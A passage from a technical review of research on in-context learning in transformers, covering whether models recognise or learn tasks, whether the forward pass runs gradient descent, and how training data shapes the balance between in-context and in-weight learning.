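A Bayesian account attributes this resistance to a strong starting belief that takes a lot of evidence to overcome. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tests a formula for how evidence changes such beliefs. The formula predicts how far a model will adopt reversed labels from the number of examples and the strength of a direct adjustment to the model's activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results on data not used to fit it. Two of Kossen and colleagues'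 findings fit this account less well. Their models remained less certain about reversed labels than about normal ones even with as many examples as the context window could hold, and the gap had stopped closing. The models also gave more weight to recent examples, whereas an ideal learner would ignore the order if it knew that the rule was constant, though not if it expected the rule to change, as topics do in ordinary text.

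### Both mechanisms in one small network

Researchers cannot trace exactly when language models recognise a task and when they learn one, because the models are too large and their training text too varied. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) therefore trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. A table of probabilities, called a Markov chain, determined which symbol was likely to follow which. Before training, the researchers drew a fixed number of these tables, K, and they generated every training sequence from one of them.

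A network can predict such sequences by identifying the table and using a copy stored in its weights, or by counting which symbols have followed which in the present sequence. Counting requires more text but works for any table, whereas the first strategy fails for a new one. Gibson and colleagues found both strategies, each in a cruder form that uses the frequencies of single symbols and a better form that uses pairs.

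The network counted pairs with an induction head that averaged over all earlier matches. For recognition, it used a different circuit, in which the first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring symbols and the second layer's attention averaged these codes over the whole sequence. This average is a task vector, which the last part of the network combined with the current symbol to make a prediction. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence that followed one table and put it into a sequence that followed another, the network's predictions switched to the first table. Todd and colleagues had made the same kind of transplant in language models, but in this network the researchers could see the whole circuit.

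The network's strategy depended on the variety of the training data. With fewer than about 94 tables, it came to rely on recognition. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it first learned to count, then gradually shifted to recognition with more training. Above 7,000, a threshold estimated from the trend, it should keep counting indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the two circuits develop relative to each other. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up recognition by telling the network which table was in use raised it tenfold. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, had already found that recognition and learning compete while language models train, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger. The upper threshold seems to depend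 on how many tables the network can store and retrieve.

Task vectors are not always a sign of recognition. Gibson and colleagues also built a reduced network with only the task-vector circuit. When the vector was large enough to hold a whole table and the training data were varied enough, this network predicted sequences from new tables about as well as counting would. A function vector in a language model could therefore either describe a rule worked out from the context or point to one stored in the weights. To tell which, researchers have to test the model on rules that were not in its training data.

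## Does the forward pass run a learning algorithm such as gradient descent?

When a model works out a new rule from examples, the forward pass has to turn the examples into the rule while the weights stay fixed. In 2022, three research groups found signs that small transformers do this by running a learning algorithm. One group identified the algorithm as gradient descent, the method used to train the weights, which would make in-context learning (the inner loop) a small, fast version of training (the outer loop).

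The claim that the forward pass runs a learning algorithm has three versions. The weakest is that a transformer can run one if someone chooses its weights for the purpose. A stronger version is that small transformers acquire such weights when researchers train them on suitable problems. The strongest is that large language models, which train on ordinary text, learn from context by running such an algorithm. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence for a weaker version as evidence for a stronger one.

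### Small transformers that learn linear rules

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights only on number problems. Each problem had a hidden rule, a list w of 20 random numbers. Each input x was also a list of 20 numbers, and its answer was y = w · x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The prompt gave a series of inputs with their answers, and the network had to predict the answer to a new input. Training used about 32 million rules, and each test used a new one.

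Twenty examples are enough to determine 20 unknown numbers. The usual method, least squares, picks the rule with the smallest total squared error on the examples, and it makes no errors once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

The network could not have done this by retrieving a similar rule from its training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the closest of its 32 million training rules would leave an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 rules was about as accurate, although the closest of those would leave an error of about 0.5. Other networks learned other kinds of rule, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Given 100 examples of a new tree, the transformer trained on trees did better than standard tree-fitting methods.

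These results show how well the networks learned, but not what method they used. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared a transformer's predictions with those of textbook methods. On problems with eight unknowns, a 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares, and much less well with a single gradient step or with averaging the answers to the most similar inputs. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fit the data equally well, and the transformer's predictions still matched those of least squares, which uses the rule with the smallest coefficients.

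Akyürek and colleagues then added random noise to the answers. The network's predictions now best matched ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large numbers in the rule to avoid fitting the noise. The best-matching penalty grew with the noise and was the same one an ideal Bayesian predictor would use.

The match also depended on the network's depth. A one-layer network came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more like least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also trained small separate networks, called probes, to read intermediate results of these algorithms from inside the transformer. The probes could read the sum of each input times its answer at around layer 7 and the estimated rule at around layer 12, which is the order in which the algorithms would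 compute them. Probes can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

### How attention can take a gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a simple recipe for weights that make one attention layer equal one step of gradient descent. Let W be the rule that the network has to learn from its context, as opposed to θ, its own fixed weights. The error of W on N examples is

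L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

and one gradient step with step size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W x_i − y_i) x_i^T.

The raised T turns the column of numbers x_i into a row, so that each term has the same shape as W. For a new input x, this step changes the prediction by

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ (y_i − W x_i)(x_i · x).

Each term multiplies the remaining error on one example by the similarity between that example's input and the new one. Attention computes a sum of the same form, multiplying each value by how well its key matches the query. If the query is the new input x, the keys are the inputs x_i, and the values are the errors y_i − W x_i, then the two sums are identical up to the factor η/N, which the layer's weights can supply. The recipe differs from an ordinary transformer in that it uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns the matches into shares adding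 up to one.

For example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule y = 2x, so the right answer for a new input x = 3 is 6. Suppose W starts at 0 and η = 0.2. With two examples, η/N is 0.1. The errors are 2 and 4, and the similarities to the new input are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The first layer therefore adds 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3 to the prediction, which is what W = 1 would give.

| Layer | Errors it reads at x = 1 and x = 2 | Added to the prediction | Prediction for x = 3 | Equivalent W |
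|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

Each layer subtracts from every example's answer the part that the rule so far explains, and passes the remainder to the next layer. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) thus become (1, 1) and (2, 2) after the first layer. Gradient descent normally updates weights on fixed data, but this network's weights stay fixed, and W appears nowhere in it.

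A network can run a real learning algorithm and still fail on unfamiliar inputs, because the step size η is part of θ and training sets it to suit the training inputs. Suppose the inputs double, so that the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8). The rule is still y = 2x, so the correct prediction for x = 3 is 6. But with η = 0.2, the first layer predicts 12, the second returns the prediction to 0, and further layers alternate between the two.

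Akyürek and colleagues had also proved that transformers can take gradient steps, though their construction is more complicated and needs several layers per step. Later work brought the proofs closer to ordinary transformers. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, covered softmax attention and problems whose answer is a category instead of a number. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, gave weights that make each layer of a softmax transformer take exactly one step of gradient descent with a rescaled gradient. These proofs show that transformers can run learning algorithms, at least for simple kinds of rule, but not whether training leads to such weights.

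### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear problems and compared it with a layer whose weights they had constructed to perform one step of gradient descent. The two layers made almost identical predictions. After a correction for scale, their weights matched, and a layer with the average of both sets of weights performed just as well. The trained layer also got worse in the same way as gradient descent when inputs were larger than in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains the close match by showing that one gradient step gives the lowest training error that such a layer can reach with any weights.

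Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps to correct for the data varying more in some directions than in others. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) describes evidence from Fu and colleagues for a different algorithm. They found that transformers improve from layer to layer much faster than gradient descent, at a rate more like that of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error to choose its steps. All these methods eventually approach the least-squares answer, so researchers can't tell which one a network uses from its final predictions.

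In these experiments, each token held both an input and its answer, unlike tokens in ordinary text. When von Oswald and colleagues gave inputs and answers as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. The first layer seemed to be used to join each input to the answer next to it. The earlier head in an induction circuit does something similar.

Other evidence suggests that the match with textbook algorithms is only approximate. Garg and colleagues found that their network still performed fairly well after several changes, such as noise in the answers or new inputs from a different region than the examples. But *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports later tests in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed once the prompts differed from those in training, which would not happen to a network that computed least squares. These failures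 do not rule out gradient descent with a fixed step size, as the example with doubled inputs shows. Work by Anwar and colleagues, cited by Zhang and Cao, is harder to reconcile with a textbook algorithm. They found that prompts designed to mislead one learner often failed to mislead another, whether it was a classical algorithm or a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights. If all these learners ran the same algorithm, the same prompts should mislead all of them.

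Small transformers learn to compute new rules from examples, and in the simplest case they do it by gradient descent. For deeper networks, a textbook algorithm summarises their behaviour well on familiar kinds of problem but probably doesn't describe the circuit exactly. The training also matters. Garg, Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues all trained their networks only on the type of problem they later tested. Zhang and Cao went further and trained a layer to imitate a gradient step, then applied it repeatedly. Their result shows that training can find weights that carry out a gradient step when the training signal already contains that step.

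Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimisers, a term for networks that run an optimisation process of their own. In these networks, that process reduces only the prediction error on the examples in a prompt. The experiments give no evidence of the wider goals that Yudkowsky warns an inner optimiser could have.

### One gradient step or a lookup?

The first layer in the worked example can also be described as a lookup in a memory of examples. Because W starts at zero, the errors are equal to the answers, 2 and 4. The layer adds up these answers, giving more weight to examples whose inputs match the new one. The network uses the difference between its predictions and the examples' answers only from the second layer on.

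With the softmax, the resemblance is even closer. Dragutinović and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere and divided them into five classes, with new classes in every context. The trained one-layer networks behaved much like one step of gradient descent in a space where similarity falls off quickly with distance, with a step size that shrinks when many examples lie near the new point. The prediction depends on an average of the examples' labels, weighted towards the nearest examples. The researchers note that this somewhat resembles methods that predict directly from stored examples.

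A single step of gradient descent can be the same computation as a lookup. The two differ over several steps, because gradient descent repeatedly corrects its errors and a lookup does not. Evidence that a language model weighs its examples by similarity therefore fits both descriptions, but evidence of repeated correction would favour gradient descent.

### Context rewritten as a change to the weights

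A more general argument seems to avoid the question of which algorithm a network runs. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of context on a transformer block is exactly equivalent to a change in its weights. A block consists of attention followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Let a be the output of attention for the current token without the context, and a′ its output with the context. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this output by a matrix of weights, M. The block gives the same result without the context if M changes by

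ΔM = M(a′ − a) a^T / ‖a‖².

Multiplying ΔM by a confirms this, because a^T a cancels ‖a‖² and leaves M(a′ − a), the difference that the context made. In the simplest case, M, a and a′ are single numbers. If M = 2, a = 3 and a′ = 4.5, the block computes 2 × 4.5 = 9 with the context. Without the context, a weight of 3 would give the same result, 3 × 3 = 9, so the context is equivalent to raising the weight from 2 to 3. In a real block, ΔM is the smallest matrix that has the same effect as the context. It has rank one, which means that the change it makes to the output depends only on the input's component along one direction.

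The network never performs this update to its weights. The formula describes a second, imaginary network that would give the same output. Dherin and colleagues add tokens of context one at a time and show that the resulting series of imaginary updates has the form of gradient descent. But as they point out, any series of changes can take this form if one can choose a suitable error function for each step. The identity also holds for every prompt, including one full of wrong answers, and for every setting of the weights, including the random ones before training. It is therefore not enough to call the updates learning, which would require separate evidence that they reduce the error on some task.

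Dherin and colleagues looked for such evidence in small transformers trained on linear problems. The imaginary updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from ordinary training on the same examples, and reduced the error at a similar rate. This supports the findings on small networks but provides little evidence about language models.

The update also depends on the token that the model is processing, because a and a′ do. Each question therefore has its own ΔM, whereas a person who learns a rule can apply the same stored knowledge to many questions. However, in tests of a one-layer transformer on linear problems, Dherin and colleagues found that a single fixed change, fitted to as many as 100 questions, could approximate the effect of a context on new ones.

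### Do large language models do it?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the founding experiments studied a different ability from the one language models have. Those experiments trained small networks on many series of inputs and answers in the same format as the tests, while language models get no such direct training. Showing that transformers can simulate gradient descent, or that they do so after training on regression, does not show that GPT-3 does.

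Shen and colleagues also compared the recipe of von Oswald and colleagues with the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. At that size, the recipe's matrices for producing keys and queries would need 4,096 ones and about 67 million zeros. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This mismatch is only weak evidence against the recipe, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, and a network that used different coordinates for its token vectors could do the same computation with hardly any zeros. The recipe's factor η/N is a bigger problem, because N, the number of examples, varies from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed.

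Changing the order of the examples is a more direct test. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before it takes a step, so their order doesn't affect the result. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. Its in-context learning therefore can't be equivalent to full-batch gradient descent, either on the model's own weights or on a small rule like W.

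One reply is that we shouldn't expect a language model to run the full-batch version, because the mask prevents it from using later examples when it processes an earlier one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, reports that with this mask the construction becomes online gradient descent, which takes a step for each example in turn. Suppose two examples conflict, (1, 2) and (1, 4), and η is again 0.2. Online gradient descent ends with W = 1.12 if the 4 comes last and W = 1.04 if the 2 does, while the full-batch version gives 0.6 either way. Because the steps do not get smaller, late examples keep their influence and the method may never settle on the best rule.

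This reply removes the contradiction but does not show that language models run online gradient descent. Shen and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on the examples with two order-sensitive methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that in-context learning was much more sensitive to order than either. However, this training updated the language model's own weights rather than a small rule held in its activations.

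Shen and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on the examples by gradient descent and compared it with the unchanged model given the same examples in its prompt. Their lists of likely next tokens overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Gradient descent also needed far more data. On news classification, it reached 42% accuracy from eight examples and 69% from 512. In-context learning achieved accuracy comparable to the 69% with only a few examples. The gap remained when the researchers trained only one matrix in one layer, where a small inner learning rule might be, but they couldn't search every part of the model for such a rule.

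As evidence that in-context learning works like gradient descent, Dai and colleagues reported that examples in the prompt changed a language model's attention outputs in a similar direction to training on those examples. Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined this evidence in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found that one of the measures was misleading, because it could give a similarity of 0.25 to two sets of random changes. With a corrected measure, on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, a trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, while a model with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored between 0.04 and 0.18. On a second measure, which compares changes in what the model attends to, the trained model scored clearly higher than the random one on only some of the datasets.

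Deutch and colleagues also explain why a close match would be surprising. Ordinary training calculates the change to an early layer from the error at the end of the network, so the change depends on all the later layers. But in a forward pass, a layer receives information only from the layers before it. When they altered gradient descent so that each layer learned from its own provisional prediction, the average similarity on the corrected measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that context acts like training on the model's own weights. But they do not rule out gradient descent on a small inner rule, because the construction of von Oswald and colleagues never passes information backwards.

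### Results from 2026

More recent studies compare language models with several kinds of learner. Narnoli and Surdeanu gave three language models, including GPT-4o-mini, up to 30 labelled texts and trained two simple classifiers on the same texts. One was logistic regression, which learns by reducing its error step by step, and the other was nearest neighbours, which picks the most common label among the most similar examples. The language models' answers matched those of nearest neighbours slightly more often than those of logistic regression. The comparison may favour nearest neighbours, because the researchers chose examples that were similar to the text being classified. On some datasets, the language models were much more accurate than both classifiers. With ten examples, GPT-4o-mini judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 92% of the time, compared with 72% and 73% for the classifiers,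 presumably because it had already learned to judge sentiment.

Some evidence does suggest learning from errors. Narnoli and Surdeanu cite Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones do, as is also true of people. A learner that adjusts in proportion to its errors would show this effect, because it makes larger errors on rare examples. But a Bayesian learner also updates more on surprising evidence, so the effect does not distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference.

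Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts containing a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They proved that attention can combine these attempts in much the same way as policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. The language models they tested attended more to higher-scoring attempts and shifted their outputs towards them, but a model that simply imitated the best attempts would do much the same.

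*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It traces how three language models with three to four billion weights learn arbitrary labels. In one prompt, "foo" followed sentences about pleasant experiences and "bar" followed complaints. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the category of each sentence into the label after it, so that the category serves as a key and the label as its value. When a new sentence arrives, about ninety heads in later layers match its category against the keys and copy the labels that fit.

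Gao and Gao tested this by changing one part of a prompt and copying the resulting activations into the model's run on the original prompt. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence from the other category but kept its label, the odds of the right answer fell by a factor of about 18, and most of the effect passed through the keys. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the answer, and this effect passed through the values. Replacing a sentence with another from the same category made almost no difference. They also found about two dozen heads that reduce the models' preference for the most recent label. Without these heads, the models favour that label too much. Sensitivity to order may therefore come partly from a bias towards recent labels that the network doesn't fully correct, rather than from the learning rule.

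This circuit resembles the first layer of the worked example, which weighs the answers by similarity. Gao and Gao describe nothing in it that corresponds to the second layer, where the network compares its provisional predictions with the examples and corrects them. They studied only two categories and at most twelve examples, so a different mechanism may handle numerical rules or long prompts. But for the kind of task researchers most often use to test in-context learning, a lookup explains the results better than repeated gradient steps. There is no good evidence so far that large language models learn from context by gradient descent in general.

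The evolution mapping does not require transformers to run gradient descent in the forward pass, as long as they can learn something new by some method. The difference between the two groups of experiments matters more to whether they can than the name of the algorithm does. The models that Gao and Gao studied could already distinguish complaints from compliments, and learned from the prompt only which made-up word stood for each. The network that Garg and colleagues trained worked out 20 unknown numbers it had not seen before, but only after training on millions of problems of exactly that form.

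## When does training produce a network that learns in context?

The small networks learned linear rules because researchers trained them on millions of learning problems. Language models train on ordinary text, which doesn't mark where one task ends and the next begins. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, treat such training data as a mixture of hidden tasks, much as Xie and colleagues do. Training a network to predict the next item rewards it for inferring the hidden task. For example, if the task is the level to which a fluctuating series keeps returning, the network can predict the next value well only if it estimates that level from earlier values.

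A network can also reduce its error by storing recurring facts in its weights. Whether it does this or learns in context depends largely on the training data.

### Bursts, rare items and shifting meanings

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to label images of handwritten characters. The network saw eight images, each followed by a label, and had to predict the label of a ninth. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label instead.

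The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. They measured in-context learning by showing the network new characters with randomly assigned labels, so memorized labels could not help. They measured in-weight learning by asking about a familiar character that did not appear in the context.

The networks learned more in context and stored less in their weights when more of the training sequences were bursty. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. The lower frequency of each character does not fully explain this, because networks trained on 1,600 characters memorised them much more slowly even when the number of exposures to each was the same. In-context learning also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences and, more surprisingly, when the drawings of each character varied more. That variation made the task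 harder, but it hampered memorising more than copying.

Ordinary text has similar features. A rare surname may appear dozens of times in one article and almost nowhere else, and "bank" tends to keep one meaning within a document but not across documents. In such cases, the context is a better guide than the information stored in the weights.

Language models can learn from context and also know a great deal from training, but most of these networks did only one or the other. Chan and colleagues trained networks that did both by making some characters much more common than others, with the probability of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^s. With s = 0, all characters were equally common and the networks learned only in context. With s = 1, they memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Greater skew weakened in-context learning. Word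 frequencies in natural languages follow the same pattern with s close to 1, although the best value for a network may depend on how it is trained.

The type of network mattered too. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, never learned in context when trained on the same data, even with as many weights as the transformer.

### How the ability fades

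Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while in-weight learning slowly improved. The network could have solved every training sequence by copying from context, so the task did not require this change. The training error kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the error would not have noticed that in-context learning had disappeared.

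The decline in in-context learning was slower with more characters, a moderate skew or a wider network, but adding layers made no consistent difference. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the decline throughout training, although those networks memorised little. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorising and copying from the context compete for space inside the network. Memorising may eventually replace copying because attention always gives some weight to the wrong items, which makes copying slightly inaccurate.

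The researchers found the same fading when they replaced the images with word representations from Meta's LLaMA models, but they did not test large language models themselves. They suggest that the many rare words in text may delay the fading in language models. In Epoch AI's board-game results, newer models have learned more from their notes, so there is no sign of a decline so far.

Context may remain important even after this fading. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on a simpler version of the task. Suppose that character X had the label 24 in training and Y had 25, but a prompt swaps the labels and the network has to label X. Early in training, the network answered 25, as in the prompt. Later it answered 24, but only because 24 appeared somewhere in the prompt.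 When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network did little better than chance.

The early and late strategies used the same attention heads in the second layer to copy a label from the prompt. In the first layer, the heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. The shared second layer helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if another strategy later replaces it. When the researchers trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve, it learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had already finished the ordinary training.

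In-context learning did not fade when the prompt contained exactly the same drawing as the question, instead of another drawing of the same character. The same change prevented fading in a 12-layer transformer. Fading is therefore not inevitable, at least when copying from context is as accurate as the alternative.

Networks can also lose things they have learned other than in-context learning. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes a network that learned linguistic rules, stored in its weights, and then lost them during a single training run. The text still contained examples of these rules, and how often the examples appeared affected whether the network kept the rules.

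### Stable and changing environments

Evolutionary biologists have a theory about when an organism should rely on its genes and when it should adjust to its surroundings. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* grow a protective helmet and a tail spine if they detect chemicals from predators. Fleas with the same genes that don't detect the chemicals grow neither, which saves energy. Biologists call this ability plasticity. It is useful when conditions change and reliable cues indicate the current ones. If conditions stay the same, a fixed trait works as well and avoids the drawbacks of plasticity. If the cues are unreliable, plasticity leads to mistakes.

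Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (also titled *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*), tested whether the same two conditions, stability and cue reliability, predict how transformers learn. They compare in-weight learning to genetic evolution and in-context learning to plasticity. Stability means that the right answers stay the same from one training step to the next, and a cue is reliable if the prompt accurately shows the current right answers.

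In one task, the network had to predict points on a wave, y = A sin(x + φ), from ten example points. Writing q for the pair (A, φ), the wave changed from step to step as

q_t = α q_{t−1} + (1 − α) q̃_t,

where q̃_t is a new random pair. With α = 0, every step brought an unrelated wave, and with α = 1 the wave never changed. The researchers made the cues less reliable by adding random noise to the example points.

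The other task used Omniglot characters, each with a hidden label, 0 or 1, that stayed the same from one step to the next with probability γ. The prompt showed two labelled characters, one of which matched the character in the question. The matching character's label was correct with probability ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 it was no better than chance. Ku and colleagues expressed stability as α = 2γ − 1 to put it on a comparable scale.

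They then gave the networks prompts that conflicted with the current training environment. If E_c is the error measured against the answer that the prompt implies, and E_w the error measured against the answer that currently holds in training, the preference for context is

S = E_w / (E_c + E_w).

For example, suppose the current wave has a height of 0.8 at some point, the prompt implies −0.4, and the network predicts −0.2. The squared errors are E_w = 1 and E_c = 0.04, so S is about 0.96 and the network is relying almost entirely on the prompt.

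Ku and colleagues trained four-layer transformers under 273 combinations of conditions, with three runs of 50,000 steps for each. The results mostly matched the biological theory. Networks relied on their weights in stable environments, and on context when the environment changed and the cues were reliable. In the Omniglot task, cue reliability mattered most as long as α was below 0.95, a level at which 2.5% of the labels changed at every step. As α approached 1, the preference for context dropped sharply.

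The Omniglot results are clearer evidence than the wave results. In the wave task, mixing each new wave with earlier ones also narrows the range of waves. By the formula above, the spread of A and φ at α = 0.8 is a third of what it is at α = 0, so a network can do fairly well by storing one typical wave. Part of the shift towards learning in the weights may therefore be due to less variety rather than more stability. The Omniglot task avoids this problem because a character's label remains equally likely to be 0 or 1 however slowly it changes.

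With perfectly reliable cues, the Omniglot networks kept relying on context even when the labels never changed. The theory predicts that plasticity will disappear in such an environment, because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer needs almost no resources to maintain in-context learning, or that the labels were too hard to memorise.

### Why the order differs between tasks

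Networks also shifted in opposite directions on the two tasks. In the Omniglot task with constant labels, they relied on context first and gradually came to rely on their weights. In the wave task at α = 0.8, they relied on their weights first and came to use context later, especially when the cues were reliable.

Ku and colleagues argue that a network first adopts the strategy that is easier to learn, even if the other works better in the long run. Memorising labels for 1,623 characters takes a lot of training, whereas copying a label from a matching image takes only a simple attention circuit. For waves, storing one typical curve is easy, but working out a new curve from ten points requires something like a regression algorithm.

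To measure the cost of learning, they added up a network's errors over the whole of training:

C = −Σ log p_i(y_i | x_i).

Here p_i is the network's prediction after it has trained on everything before item i. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets this sum as the length of a message that transmits the answers one by one, when sender and receiver both learn from the answers already sent. If a fast learner gives three correct answers in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, its message is about 1.4 bits long, using base-2 logarithms. A learner that is still guessing evenly between two labels each time needs 3 bits.

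Ku and colleagues measured how hard each strategy was to learn in an environment that strongly favoured it. In-context learning was easier for Omniglot and in-weight learning was easier for waves. In each case, the easier strategy appeared first.

The researchers then made the labels easier to learn in the weights by reducing the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100. Seeing every character at least once takes about 13,000 random draws on average with the full set, but only about 520 with the smaller one. With 100 characters and nearly constant labels, the order reversed, with the network relying on its weights first and switching to context later. This is better evidence that the difficulty of learning in the weights affects the order than the comparison between tasks, which differ in many other ways. But that difficulty explains only which strategy came first. The later switch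 to context may be partly due to the training schedule, which made the weight updates smaller over time and so left the weights less able to follow labels that were still changing.

### Genetic assimilation

Ku and colleagues compare the move from context to weights with genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed an environmental cue comes to appear without it. The biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated this in fruit flies, in work published in 1953. He exposed pupae to heat, which caused some of them to develop wings without the usual cross-veins, and bred only from those flies. After repeated selection, some flies developed such wings without heat. The heat had revealed which flies were prone to the trait, and selection, not the heat, made the gene variants behind it more common.

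In the Omniglot task, the prompt corresponds to the heat. At first the network cannot give the right label without the prompt, but after enough training in a stable environment it can answer from its weights. The comparison is less exact for the two-layer network of 2025, because that network still needed the correct label somewhere in its prompt, whereas a fly that had undergone assimilation would need no heat.

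Plasticity can also speed up evolution, through what biologists call the Baldwin effect. Individuals that adjust to a new environment survive long enough for selection to favour genes that make the adjustment unnecessary. In their slides on the study, Ku and colleagues ask whether early in-context learning might help a network to store solutions in its weights. In the 2025 study, the second layer of the later strategy instead made in-context learning easier to acquire.

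### Variety in the training tasks

A network that uses its context may still fail on new tasks, because it can use the prompt only to identify a task it has memorised, as the experiments with Markov chains showed. The variety of training tasks strongly affects whether it also learns to solve new tasks from the prompt.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In one of the paper's three settings, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. Training uses D urns, each with its own mix of colours. A memorising predictor works out which of the D urns the balls came from, while a generalising predictor allows for any mix and estimates it from the colours drawn so far. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training urns but more complex,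 because it has to store the mix for every urn.

In their account, a transformer's output is a weighted average of the two predictions. The log odds in favour of memorising are

γ N^{1−a} ΔL − ΔC,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in accuracy, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and a determine how fast training builds up evidence. Early on, the penalty dominates and the network generalises. With more training, the advantage in accuracy can outweigh it, and generalisation fades. The crossover comes at

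N* = (ΔC / (γ ΔL))^{1/(1−a)}.

Adding urns increases the penalty and makes the two predictions more alike, so the crossover comes later. If a were 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would quadruple the time to reach the crossover.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted three constants per setting, and the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training. In linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. Even with many tasks, the networks moved slowly towards memorising. A network that seems to generalise for good above some threshold, such as the 7,000 tables that Gibson and colleagues estimated, may therefore still shift to memorising after very long training. But if the two predictors become almost identical, that shift might never happen.

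How much the training tasks differ from one another also matters. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear rules y = w · x, where w was a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained the networks only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one and tested them on the rest. When that angle was less than about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on directions inside the training range. When it was larger, they did about equally well on all directions, including those almost opposite the fixed one. With noisy answers, the change happened at about 135 degrees.

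Generalising beyond the training range is a smaller extrapolation than the angles suggest, because in ten dimensions most directions lie close to a right angle from any given one. A range of 120 degrees includes about 94% of them. However, transformers trained on a range of 45 degrees, which includes less than 1%, also showed some ability to generalise. An ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior included only rules from the training range would never choose one outside it. The transformers generalised because they had not fully adapted to their training tasks.

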